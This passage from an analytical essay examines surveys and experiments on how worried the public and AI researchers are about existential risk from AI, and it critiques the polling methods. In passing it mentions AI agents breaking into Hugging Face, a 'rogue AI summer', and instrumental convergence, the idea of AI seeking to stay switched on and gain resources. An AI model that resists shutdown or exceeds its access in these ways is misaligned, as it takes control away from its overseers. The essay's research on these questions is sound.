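Other survey figures can just as easily make experts seem more worried than the public. In another survey, 51 percent of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10 percent or more. Only 34 percent of Americans mention AI when asked what could wipe out the human race.

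The 73 percent comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a similar poll for the news outlet Politico. The 34 percent comes from Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. For experts, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives the 3 percent figure. The 51 percent comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises that survey in Hungarian.

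| | Closed questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Public (United States, 2026) | 73% are concerned that AI could threaten human survival; 63% see at least a moderate risk that it will destroy humanity | 34% name AI among three likely causes of extinction |
| Experts (many countries, 2024) | 51% put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more | 3% name existential risk as their greatest worry about AI |

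Each cell holds answers to a different question, so subtracting one from another would be misleading. The experts also answered about two years earlier than the public, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Asking people directly

Quinnipiac's 73 percent combines the 38 percent who were very concerned and the 35 percent who were somewhat concerned about the possibility that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Like Dana, people can be very concerned about something they think is unlikely.

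When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Many of the 73 percent may therefore be picturing a terrorist or a dictator using AI. That could also end in extinction, but not by the route the five-step argument describes, so a campaigner who wants to talk about misalignment can't assume that these people already agree with her.

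The Politico poll used stronger words. The firm Public First asked 2,064 adults online how great the risk was that advanced AI would destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune, 17 percent said it was almost certain to, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one, for a total of 63 percent. About half thought AI leaders who give such warnings believe them, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

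Concern was only slightly partisan. Of the people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70 percent saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 percent of Donald Trump's voters. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) adds that 17 percent of each group chose "almost certain". But Public First did its interviews from 13 to 15 September, less than a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation and just after the head of Anthropic had called for a slowdown, and these events probably made people more worried.

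In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same poll, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. These answers don't conflict, since a helpful product can still be dangerous, but they suggest that fear of AI doesn't deter people from using it.

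In a YouGov poll from spring 2023, 17 percent of Americans thought it very likely that AI would cause human extinction, and another 27 percent thought it somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, thought these figures were surprisingly high. YouGov had set no deadline, so people might have been thinking of the very distant future. That April, Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults about fixed periods. Only 9 percent thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 percent within fifty.

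Adding a fifty-year time limit to the question seems to halve the share of people who are worried. Some of the difference may come from the answer options, because Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely", and some people who chose it might have told YouGov "somewhat likely". Either way, campaigners who quote the share of people who expect extinction should give the time frame.

Rethink Priorities also doubted that "concerned" means what readers assume. YouGov had found 46 percent of Americans very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. People could say they are concerned because they think this is likely, because it would be terrible, or because they often worry about it. Rethink Priorities therefore asked in 2023 how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and 72 percent said only a little or not at all. That share would probably be lower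 now, but the two polls were only weeks apart, so events can't explain much of the difference between them.

Asking people for a probability doesn't settle what the public believes. In another American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was about 15 percent, but the most common answer was about 1 percent. The Existential Risk Observatory also asked for probabilities and found that many people gave a figure, sometimes a high one, even when they showed no sign of seeing AI as a threat to humanity.

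### Waiting for people to mention AI

The Observatory prefers an open question, which asks people to list, in order of probability, three events that could cause human extinction within the next hundred years. It counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware, but not someone who writes only "technology". Someone who writes "robots" because of the *Terminator* films therefore counts the same as someone who has read Bostrom.

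The share of the Observatory's American respondents who named AI was 7 percent in December 2022, 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024 and 24 percent in December 2025. It was 34 percent after what the Observatory calls the "rogue AI summer" of 2026.

Each survey had about 300 respondents, so the 34 percent is 102 people. If they were a random sample of American adults, the usual margin of error would be

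$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.34 \times 0.66}{300}} \approx 0.054,$$

or about 5 points either way. The true share would then probably lie between 29 and 39 percent. The 1.96 is there because a pollster who drew sample after sample and worked out such a range each time would catch the true share in about 95 percent of them.

The rise from 24 to 34 percent is less certain than either figure, because both surveys contribute error:

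$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.24 \times 0.76}{300} + \frac{0.34 \times 0.66}{300}} \approx 0.072.$$

A rise of 10 points that could be off by 7 is probably real, but it could be anywhere from 3 to 17 points. The rise from 12 to 15 percent could easily be chance. The Observatory also says in its title that the curve is steepening. It reasonably calls this claim "somewhat more speculative", since the claim depends on comparing two rises that are each uncertain by 6 or 7 points.

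These margins leave out a problem that a bigger sample wouldn't solve. The Observatory finds its respondents on Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for money. They have chosen to sign up, and they may differ from everyone else in ways that affect their answers. Suppose half the people on the panel follow technology news, and half of those name AI, while only 18 percent of the others do. The survey will report 34 percent. If only a quarter of American adults follow technology news, the true share is

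$$0.25 \times 50 + 0.75 \times 18 = 26 \text{ percent.}$$

The survey's estimate would be 8 points too high, even with 300,000 respondents. Pollsters try to correct for this by giving more weight to respondents from groups that are underrepresented in their sample. That works only for traits, such as age or education, that they have asked about and whose frequency in the population they know.

But if the panel is always unusual in the same way, comparing one survey with the next cancels much of the error. So the Observatory's trend is better evidence than any single percentage, and the Observatory itself says the 34 percent is not "a very meaningful number". The trend could still mislead if the panel has changed, and people who earn money from small online jobs have a particular reason to notice what AI can do.

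Readers on LessWrong raised another objection when Existential Risk Observatory published the 24 percent figure. Someone may know all about existential risk from AI and still think three other things are more likely to kill everyone. The Observatory's author agreed but doubted this made much difference, because most people rarely think about human extinction and have few other causes in mind.

A British survey suggests that the competing risks do matter. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities put almost the same question to 1,452 adults, also on Prolific, and weighted their answers by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote. It estimated that 9 percent of British adults would name AI, about the same as natural disasters. Climate change came first at 58 percent, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42 percent, pandemics at 37 percent, and cosmic events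 such as asteroid strikes at 25 percent.

Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI. This puzzled Rethink Priorities because the party's manifesto had not raised concerns about AI. One possible explanation it considered was that Reform voters seldom mention climate change, which leaves room in their answers to name another risk. If so, part of any rise in awareness of AI could come from people forgetting about another danger. Covid-19, for example, was fresher in people's minds when the Observatory began its series in December 2022 than it is now.

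YouGov had asked the British public a similar question in 2023, but let people choose up to three dangers from a list. Seventeen percent chose AI, nearly twice the share who named it in the open survey, even though most people seem to have picked only two items. Nuclear war got 55 percent, climate change 38, pandemics 29 and an asteroid 20. AI ranked about the same with both methods. Rethink Priorities suggests that its share was higher with the list either because people don't think of AI until they see it there, or because they do think of it but are afraid of looking silly.

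A question in the 2023 American poll is relevant to the second reason. Rethink Priorities asked people what percentage of Americans would call extinction by AI within ten years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18 percent and the median 13, while 9 percent of respondents had called it that likely themselves. Some respondents may have been embarrassed to admit the belief but still attributed it to others. Or people may simply overestimate how worried others are, perhaps because they have seen the headlines.

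The same poll, taken a month after the pause letter, asked Americans which cause of extinction was most likely. Forty-two percent chose nuclear war, 8 percent chose a pandemic, and 4 percent chose AI, which came last among the five specific dangers.

### Two surveys of one profession

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks them for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This question is broader than those put to the public, because it includes futures in which people survive but are disempowered. Newspapers often report the answers as estimates of extinction, which makes them sound more alarming than they are.

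For the latest round, AI Impacts wrote in December 2024 to 19,874 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It received 2,052 replies (10 percent) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. It published the results in September 2026, when they were more than 18 months old. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question combined, 51 percent of researchers gave a chance of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave a chance of at least 25 percent.

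*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 5 percent in the 2023 round. The median doubled in a year, but the mean rose only from about 16 percent to 18, which is probably a better guide to how much opinion changed. The median can jump because people like round numbers and few answer 7 percent. If 45 percent of researchers say 10 or more, the median can be 5, and if 51 percent do, it rises to 10.

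Experts are also sensitive to wording. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI, and the median answer was 10 percent. Losing control is only one way AI could destroy humanity, so this figure should have been lower than the one for the broader question.

In the 2024 round, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they didn't give even odds that every occupation would be automated until 2098. It is unclear why people would still be employed during the 56 years in between, and Portfolio reports that the survey team can't fully explain the gap.

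The low response rate matters more than the wording if the researchers who reply differ from those who don't. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that many researchers who aren't worried about AI never opened the 2023 survey, which 15 percent of those invited completed. If only a quarter of the people who didn't reply in 2024 would have given a chance of 10 percent or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 28 percent instead of 51.

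At least one expert is known to have declined to take part in AI Impacts' survey because of its questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read the questions in 2023 and thought that asking them in this way promoted the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. The survey also misses some very worried people, because AI Impacts finds its experts through published papers, and the companies that build the most powerful systems publish less than they used to.

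O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, share some of Dietterich's doubts. They think AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that a percentage hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. In June and July 2024 they asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers into about fifty categories by hand. Malicious use came first, with 10.6 percent of answers, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4 percent, or about 126 people.

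The answers were split among fifty categories, and no single worry got a large share. The most common got barely a tenth of the answers, and existential risk had about a third as many mentions. Its share also depends on how narrowly the categories are defined. "Alignment and control" was counted separately and got another 4 percent, including a researcher who feared making high-stakes decisions with an AI that might not be aligned with our interests. If nobody was counted in both categories, the two together come to 7.4 percent, slightly more than jobs. Karanam, who coded most of the answers, acknowledges this larger group in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* but still calls such fears a small fraction of the whole.

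O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3 percent as a corrective to the prominence of existential risk in the media, but the difference is modest. Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in 7 percent of the news articles that reported harms from AI, about twice the rate at which researchers named it.

The 3 percent and the 51 percent don't contradict each other. A researcher could think there is a 10 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity this century and also be certain that it will fill the next election with fake videos. She could honestly answer "10 percent" to AI Impacts and "misinformation" to University College London. The AI Impacts survey contains evidence that many researchers think this way. Asked which developments of the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern, 83 percent chose the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, and 46 percent chose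 powerful AI with badly set goals. Only one of the two surveys is quoted for this finding, but misinformation ranked well above misalignment in both.

Neither sample is clearly better, since more than nine-tenths of the people invited to each survey are missing from the results. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6 percent, but this counts everyone who started the survey. They invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3 percent, which is close to the 4 percent that AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives when comparing the survey unfavourably with its own. AI Impacts' rate in 2024, calculated the same way, was 8 percent.

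### Giving both groups the same question

The two open questions in the table differ more than the closed ones do. The Observatory asked the public about causes of extinction, while O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers about AI. Researchers would be much more likely to name AI as an extinction risk if asked to list three things that could wipe out humanity than if asked for a single worry about AI. So we can't conclude from the 34 percent and the 3 percent that the public is more alarmed than the experts.

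The closed questions are a little easier to compare. The median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was about 15 percent among Americans surveyed by Rethink Priorities, while the researchers' median was 5 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024. The researchers' question had no deadline and let them count disempowerment, both of which should have raised their estimates. If the public's estimates are meaningful, the public is somewhat more pessimistic than researchers on this measure.

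Concern is harder to compare because the surveys offered different answer options. Forty-six percent of the researchers thought misaligned AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 38 percent of the public told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about human survival and another 35 percent were somewhat concerned. The public is far more worried than the experts if "somewhat" is as strong as "substantial", but the experts may be more worried if it is weaker.

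For less dramatic harms, O'Donovan and colleagues avoided these difficulties by asking researchers questions that Britain's Office for National Statistics had put to the public in 2023. Both groups chose from a list of ways AI could harm people's lives, and both had the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was people spending less time with each other. The researchers came from 92 countries and the public only from Britain, but researchers working in Britain didn't answer very differently from the rest.

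The two groups disagreed much more about the benefits. Among the British public, 36 percent did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1 percent of the researchers. Twenty-eight percent of the public and 9 percent of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 56 percent of AI experts and 17 percent of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports lower figures for both groups, with 33 percent of people who work with AI and 10 percent of the public in favour. That is a gap of 23 points, compared with 39 in the Pew survey.

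People often have both hopes and fears about AI. In a study by Bao and others, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group of the 2,352 AI scientists, 41 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with only 21 percent of the public sample. The heads of AI companies talk in roughly the same way. Many of these scientists would count as optimists in a poll that covered only whether AI will do more good than harm, and some would count as alarmed in a poll that covered only extinction.

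The public also expects AI to develop more slowly than experts do. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks experts and ordinary people to make the same predictions, and Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress in 71 percent of them. For example, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median guess was 10 percent.

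The public expects slower AI progress than experts do but is at least as frightened. This is a reason to doubt that the polls show people have accepted the argument for existential risk. Someone who had worked through its five steps would expect AI to improve very quickly and would fear it for that reason. The public's fear must come partly from somewhere else, such as the misuse that worried most of Quinnipiac's respondents, or distrust. In the same poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

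Campaigners therefore waste some of their time when they make the same argument to everyone. The public mostly needs persuading that AI will become very powerful, while experts mostly need persuading that it may then be very dangerous.

### Which experts?

AI Impacts counts as an expert anyone who has recently published at one of six venues. O'Donovan and colleagues invited a broader group of researchers whose AI papers were posted to an online archive, including people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it. Pew chose its 1,013 experts in a different way. None of these groups consists mainly of people who study how an advanced AI might escape control.

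People who study the subject give higher estimates. The Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, published by SMARTmania, describes interviews that Jeffrey Ladish's organisation, Palisade Research, filmed with current and former staff of the leading laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10 percent, which he called absurdly high.

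Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, and people with something to say were the most likely to agree. Safety researchers also chose their jobs partly because they were worried, so their concern is unsurprising. They may still be right, and they have read the arguments. Mary Phuong, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her.

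A different group of experts can be just as divided. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 272 specialists from various countries, who each chose the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 27 percent, followed by the centralisation of power with 24 percent. Because the period was so short, someone who expects superintelligence in 2035 would have had to leave it out.

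The most recent survey suggests that AI researchers and the public have similar fears. Playtech's Romanian-language *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews surveyed 103 published researchers in early October 2026. Thirty percent found it highly plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent found it somewhat plausible. Together, that is almost exactly the 63 percent of the public who told Public First there was at least a moderate risk of destruction. The match is partly luck, because the questions differ and a sample of 103 has a margin of error of about 9 points. Like the public, most of the researchers worried more about what people would do with AI. Nearly half still expected its long-term effect on humanity to be good.

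Most of this evidence about the public comes from the United States and Britain. The Existential Risk Observatory also asked its open question in the Netherlands, where 11 percent named AI, compared with about 7 percent of Americans at the time. With samples of a few hundred, that difference could be chance. The surveys of researchers are somewhat more international. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote in English to researchers who had published in English, and only 8 percent of those who gave a country worked in China, which has a far larger share of the world's AI researchers.

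*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about what they knew of the case for existential risk and what they thought of it. Only 21 percent had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Step four depends on this idea, and Yudkowsky's point about switches is an example of it. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

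Field had experts rate statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). AI safety researchers gave "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" an average of 1.6, academics 3.3 and engineers 3.6. But all three groups tended to agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 77 percent of the whole sample did. Since 43 percent thought the risks were overstated, at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. Unlike the colleagues who thought David Krueger was crazy in 2013, these experts seem to take the risks seriously, even though they think the risks are overstated.

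Learning about instrumental convergence may make experts worry, or experts who already worry may be more likely to read about it. If learning about it causes worry, campaigners could change many experts' minds by explaining the idea to the 79 percent who don't know it. If worry comes first, many of those experts may still think the risk is overstated after hearing the explanation. Field's survey can't separate these explanations because he asked everyone only once. Separating them would require teaching the idea to a random half of a group of experts and then asking the whole group how worried they are.

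## Do warnings persuade, and do they crowd out concern about present harms?

A randomised experiment could show whether hearing the argument makes people worry, which Field's survey couldn't. Large random groups start out much alike, so if only one gets a warning, the warning must have caused any clear difference in their later answers. Few researchers have run such experiments on existential risk. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI, and only about one in eight used a survey experiment. They were surprised that hardly any of the empirical studies dealt with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

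### Headlines about extinction and concern about bias

Critics such as Timnit Gebru say that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether it distracts individual readers. They ran three experiments in 2024 on Prolific, the paid survey site that the Existential Risk Observatory also uses. They questioned 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

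Three groups of participants read five headlines, each with the opening lines of the article. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about its immediate dangers and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the tone would be the same for each group. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened.

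The warnings persuaded people a little. On a scale from 1 to 5, headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. A rise of 0.25 equals the average effect of one reader in four moving up a point and the rest not changing.

The same headlines didn't consistently make people less concerned about immediate harms. In February, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly (0.18 points) more capable of causing immediate harms. The exception was May, when they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. In June, they rated that impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

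Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. By the usual standard, about one in twenty tests for an effect that doesn't exist gives a false positive, so 69 such tests would produce three or four. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this, the drop in May narrowly missed statistical significance.

Failing to find a drop doesn't prove that there was none, but the June experiment was large enough to limit its size. The published p-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.146, so the effect on the rated impact of immediate harms probably lay in the range

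$$0.11 \pm 1.96 \times 0.146 \approx -0.18 \text{ to } 0.40.$$

A drop of more than a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale is therefore unlikely. The May result falls well outside this range. Half of the May sample was British, and each participant rated one statement of each kind instead of all of them, but it is unclear whether either difference matters. Averaging the two results gives a drop of about 0.15 points, which would hardly justify avoiding warnings about extinction.

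Participants rated the impact of existential risks about as high as that of immediate risks or benefits. This is also strange, because someone who took the question literally should give human extinction the highest rating and biased software a lower one. Participants may have rated everything highly, or they may not have been picturing everyone's death.

The researchers are unlikely to have wanted to defend the warnings. When Hoes announced the results on social media, she wrote that people prioritise current threats over "sci-fi doom". The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to that phrase, but notes that any bias the wording reveals would have worked against the finding.

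The experiments answer the claim about readers because a reader's concern isn't a fixed quantity, and someone can rate their concern about both bias and extinction at nine out of ten. But front pages, budgets and legislators' time are limited, and the experiments didn't test how warnings affect them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Testing that would require comparing budgets, hearings and front pages before and after a wave of warnings. Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems, according to a statement from the University of Zurich.

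### Frightening articles and hopeful ones

Five headlines are a fairly weak warning, but participants in another experiment read a whole article. Johanna describes this experiment, from her master's dissertation at Oxford, in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of three versions of the article. All three versions explained that AI was advancing quickly and could lead to catastrophe through misuse or misalignment. The first covered only the risks, the second stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

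The frightening version of the article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most. Of those who read it, 9 percent called the risk extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people compared with 6. The share of its readers who called the risk extremely low was a third of the control group's.

This counts against Trippenbach and colleagues' view that reminders of death lead most people to dismiss a warning. Johanna's readers found the frightening article less credible than the hopeful one, so some may have resisted it as the theory predicts, but on average it still changed their views more.

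The effect on policy support varied by policy. All three versions of the article increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest among people who had read the hopeful version, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. The frightening version produced the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development. The hopeful and frightening versions also made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about the risks in the next six months.

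Johanna concluded that people support regulation partly because they are afraid and partly because they believe it would work. If she is right, a campaigner who says only that everyone will die gives people only one of those reasons. But she randomly assigned the articles people read, not how afraid they were or whether they believed regulation would work. People who already trusted the government may have been more likely both to think regulation would work and to want it, whichever article they read.

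She also used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone could explain the differences, as a representative of the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out to her. Johanna asks readers to be cautious, because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and struggled to choose among statistical methods. Her experiment is the best of these for comparing tones, but somebody should repeat it with several articles of each kind.

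### Asking the same people before and after

The Existential Risk Observatory took a simpler approach, without a control group. Alexia Georgiadis, in *Paper summary*, reports ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants answered the same questions before and after reading an article or watching a video about existential risk from AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Videos worked better than articles.

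Georgiadis also asked the Observatory's open question about causes of extinction both times, and counted anyone who added AI to the list or moved it higher. On average 40 percent did so, but the measure ignores people who removed AI or moved it lower. If the article had no effect, and people who were unsure of their answers shuffled them so that 20 percent moved AI up and 20 percent moved it down, Georgiadis would still conclude that the article had raised awareness in 20 percent of its readers.

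The 40 percent figure may also mostly reflect short-term memory, since participants had just read or watched something about AI ending humanity. More surprisingly, roughly half of all participants must have read or watched a warning about AI and then named three other things. Awareness didn't rise for 60 percent of participants, and at most a small minority of those can have named AI beforehand, because few people named it unprompted in the Observatory's surveys at that time.

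Greater awareness did not make people more willing to involve the military in AI development. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that warnings will start an arms race, although that fear is about how governments will react, and the participants were recruited on Prolific.

*AI x-risk in the news* describes a second test, in which the Observatory showed people news items and asked how concerned they were on a scale from 0 to 10. An item from *The Economist* raised median concern by more than 2.5 points. The Observatory suggests that trusted publications may be more persuasive, but the items also differed in content. It could separate the two effects by showing everyone the same text and changing only the name of the publication.

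Both tests recruited participants through Prolific. One reader of the *Paper summary* on the Effective Altruism Forum warned that Prolific's panel is liberal and educated, and that 74 percent of it had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Another reader, who was planning a similar project, didn't want success to mean that "X% more people now have a new nightmare". The post's author replied that people have a right to know, and that nobody he knew wished they hadn't heard about climate change in the nineties.

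### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes. Audience questions took another 13 minutes. This format gave the argument much more room than a headline does, and it was close to the kind of conversation Vaughan recommended for complicated ideas. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience.

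About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered both surveys. Kestin and Soares asked attendees to estimate the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent.

The median's rise from 50 to 70 percent makes the evening sound more persuasive than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so 50 stands for "40 to 60 percent" and 70 for "60 to 80 percent". The median therefore rises 20 points as soon as the middle person moves up from the first of these ranges to the second. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

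Of the 35 who did change, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Kestin and Soares compare this with what would happen if moves in either direction were equally likely:

$$\frac{(29/35)^{29} \times (6/35)^{6}}{(1/2)^{35}} \approx 3{,}700.$$

The result is about 3,700 times as likely if people tended to move up in the observed proportion as if they moved at random. This almost rules out chance, but it doesn't show why they moved up.

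A control group would help show whether the talk itself raised people's estimates. News from outside is an unlikely explanation, because the event lasted about an hour. But people may have raised their estimates out of politeness to a speaker they had just enjoyed, or because answering a question twice made them think harder about it. Kestin and Soares accept that social pressure is possible, though the survey was anonymous. Comparing this audience with one that answered the same questions around a talk about black holes would show how much the repetition mattered. Testing for politeness would require a much later follow-up or a record of what people did.

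Self-selection limits what we can infer about people outside the room, though it doesn't make the rise among attendees any less real. The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with a frightening title, and people who would find that title absurd stayed away. Before the talk, attendees put the risk at about three times the average that AI researchers had given in 2023. A campaigner can reasonably expect similar results from similar talks, but not from an advertisement that reaches everybody.

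The audience also shrank between the surveys. Forty people answered only the first, and some of them may have left because the talk annoyed them. If all 40 had kept their original opinions, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey would be

$$\frac{89 \times 6.4}{129} \approx 4.4 \text{ points.}$$

The table shows that people who knew less about the subject changed their views more. The table excludes one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

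| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is what we would expect if arguments persuade people only when they are new. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People surprised by the talk might well decide that they had known very little, which would produce the same pattern even if their prior knowledge made no difference. Asking at the start would have avoided this problem.

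The fall among experts comes from two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more from Kestin's counterarguments, such as the idea that language models might understand human values because they learn from human writing. That is plausible, but a change in two people is too small to need much explanation.

Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had a strong interest in a good result. The paper is fairly open about its limits, and the counts are simple. His interest shows mainly in the abstract, which reports the medians but not the much smaller rise in the average.

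### Which message people prefer

Messages about existential risk were the least compelling of six themes that Trippenbach and colleagues tested on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The other themes were jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health, and each theme had three messages. Each respondent saw four of the 18 messages at a time, picked the most and the least compelling, and did this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. The result supports the researchers' case for starting from familiar harms.

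The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They measured which messages people found compelling, without requiring anyone to act, and treated the result as a measure of mobilisation.

The method also ranks messages without measuring how many people would act on each. In one town, 80 percent of people might sign a petition about jobs and 70 percent might sign one about extinction. In another, 3 percent might sign the first petition and 1 percent the second. If people picked the messages they were readiest to act on, jobs would beat extinction in both towns. A campaigner could use either message in the first town but probably neither in the second, and the ranking would not show this difference.

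The researchers' own focus groups give another reason for doubt. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain, a response that puts no pressure on legislators.

Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme. One of the mental health messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", scored badly enough to pull down the theme's average. Without it, mental health scored about zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. Better wording might have raised the score for extinction too. Still, existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and it did best among people aged 18 to 24, for whom it came fourth. That consistency makes bad luck with the wording a less likely explanation.

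The authors had a stake in the answer, since it supports the strategy the Seismic Foundation recommends, and one of them works for Blue State, an agency that runs campaigns. They had reason to want to be right about strategy, but not to make extinction look unimportant. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that fear of death or the other psychological obstacles affect how people respond to warnings about AI.

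Their results are compatible with Johanna's. A frightening article may convince people that extinction is a real danger, even if they would rather hear about their jobs. A campaigner who needs votes next year and one who wants people to understand the danger could sensibly choose different messages.

A researcher could find out what mobilises people by sending each message to a different random group and counting the letters each group writes. Hoes and Gilardi partly did this by including a petition for responsible AI development among their measures, but the main text of their article reports results only for the ratings.

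### Pandora's box and killer robots

Some critics blame the style of coverage more than its subject. Obozintsev (2018), in *From Skynet to Siri*, tested what communication researchers call the *Pandora's box* frame, in which scientists have released something they can't control. She made four versions of a *New York Times* article about software that recognises emotions. One stressed progress, one stressed the dangers, one stressed both, and one stressed neither. She assigned them at random to students at an American university, 176 of whom completed the survey.

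In Obozintsev's experiment, the frightening version didn't make students more worried or afraid, or change their opinions of AI. The only clear result was that students who read about both the benefits and the dangers felt more hopeful and enthusiastic. Obozintsev tested two frames and their combination on about a dozen measures, or roughly 36 tests, so one or two positive results would be likely even if the articles had no effect.

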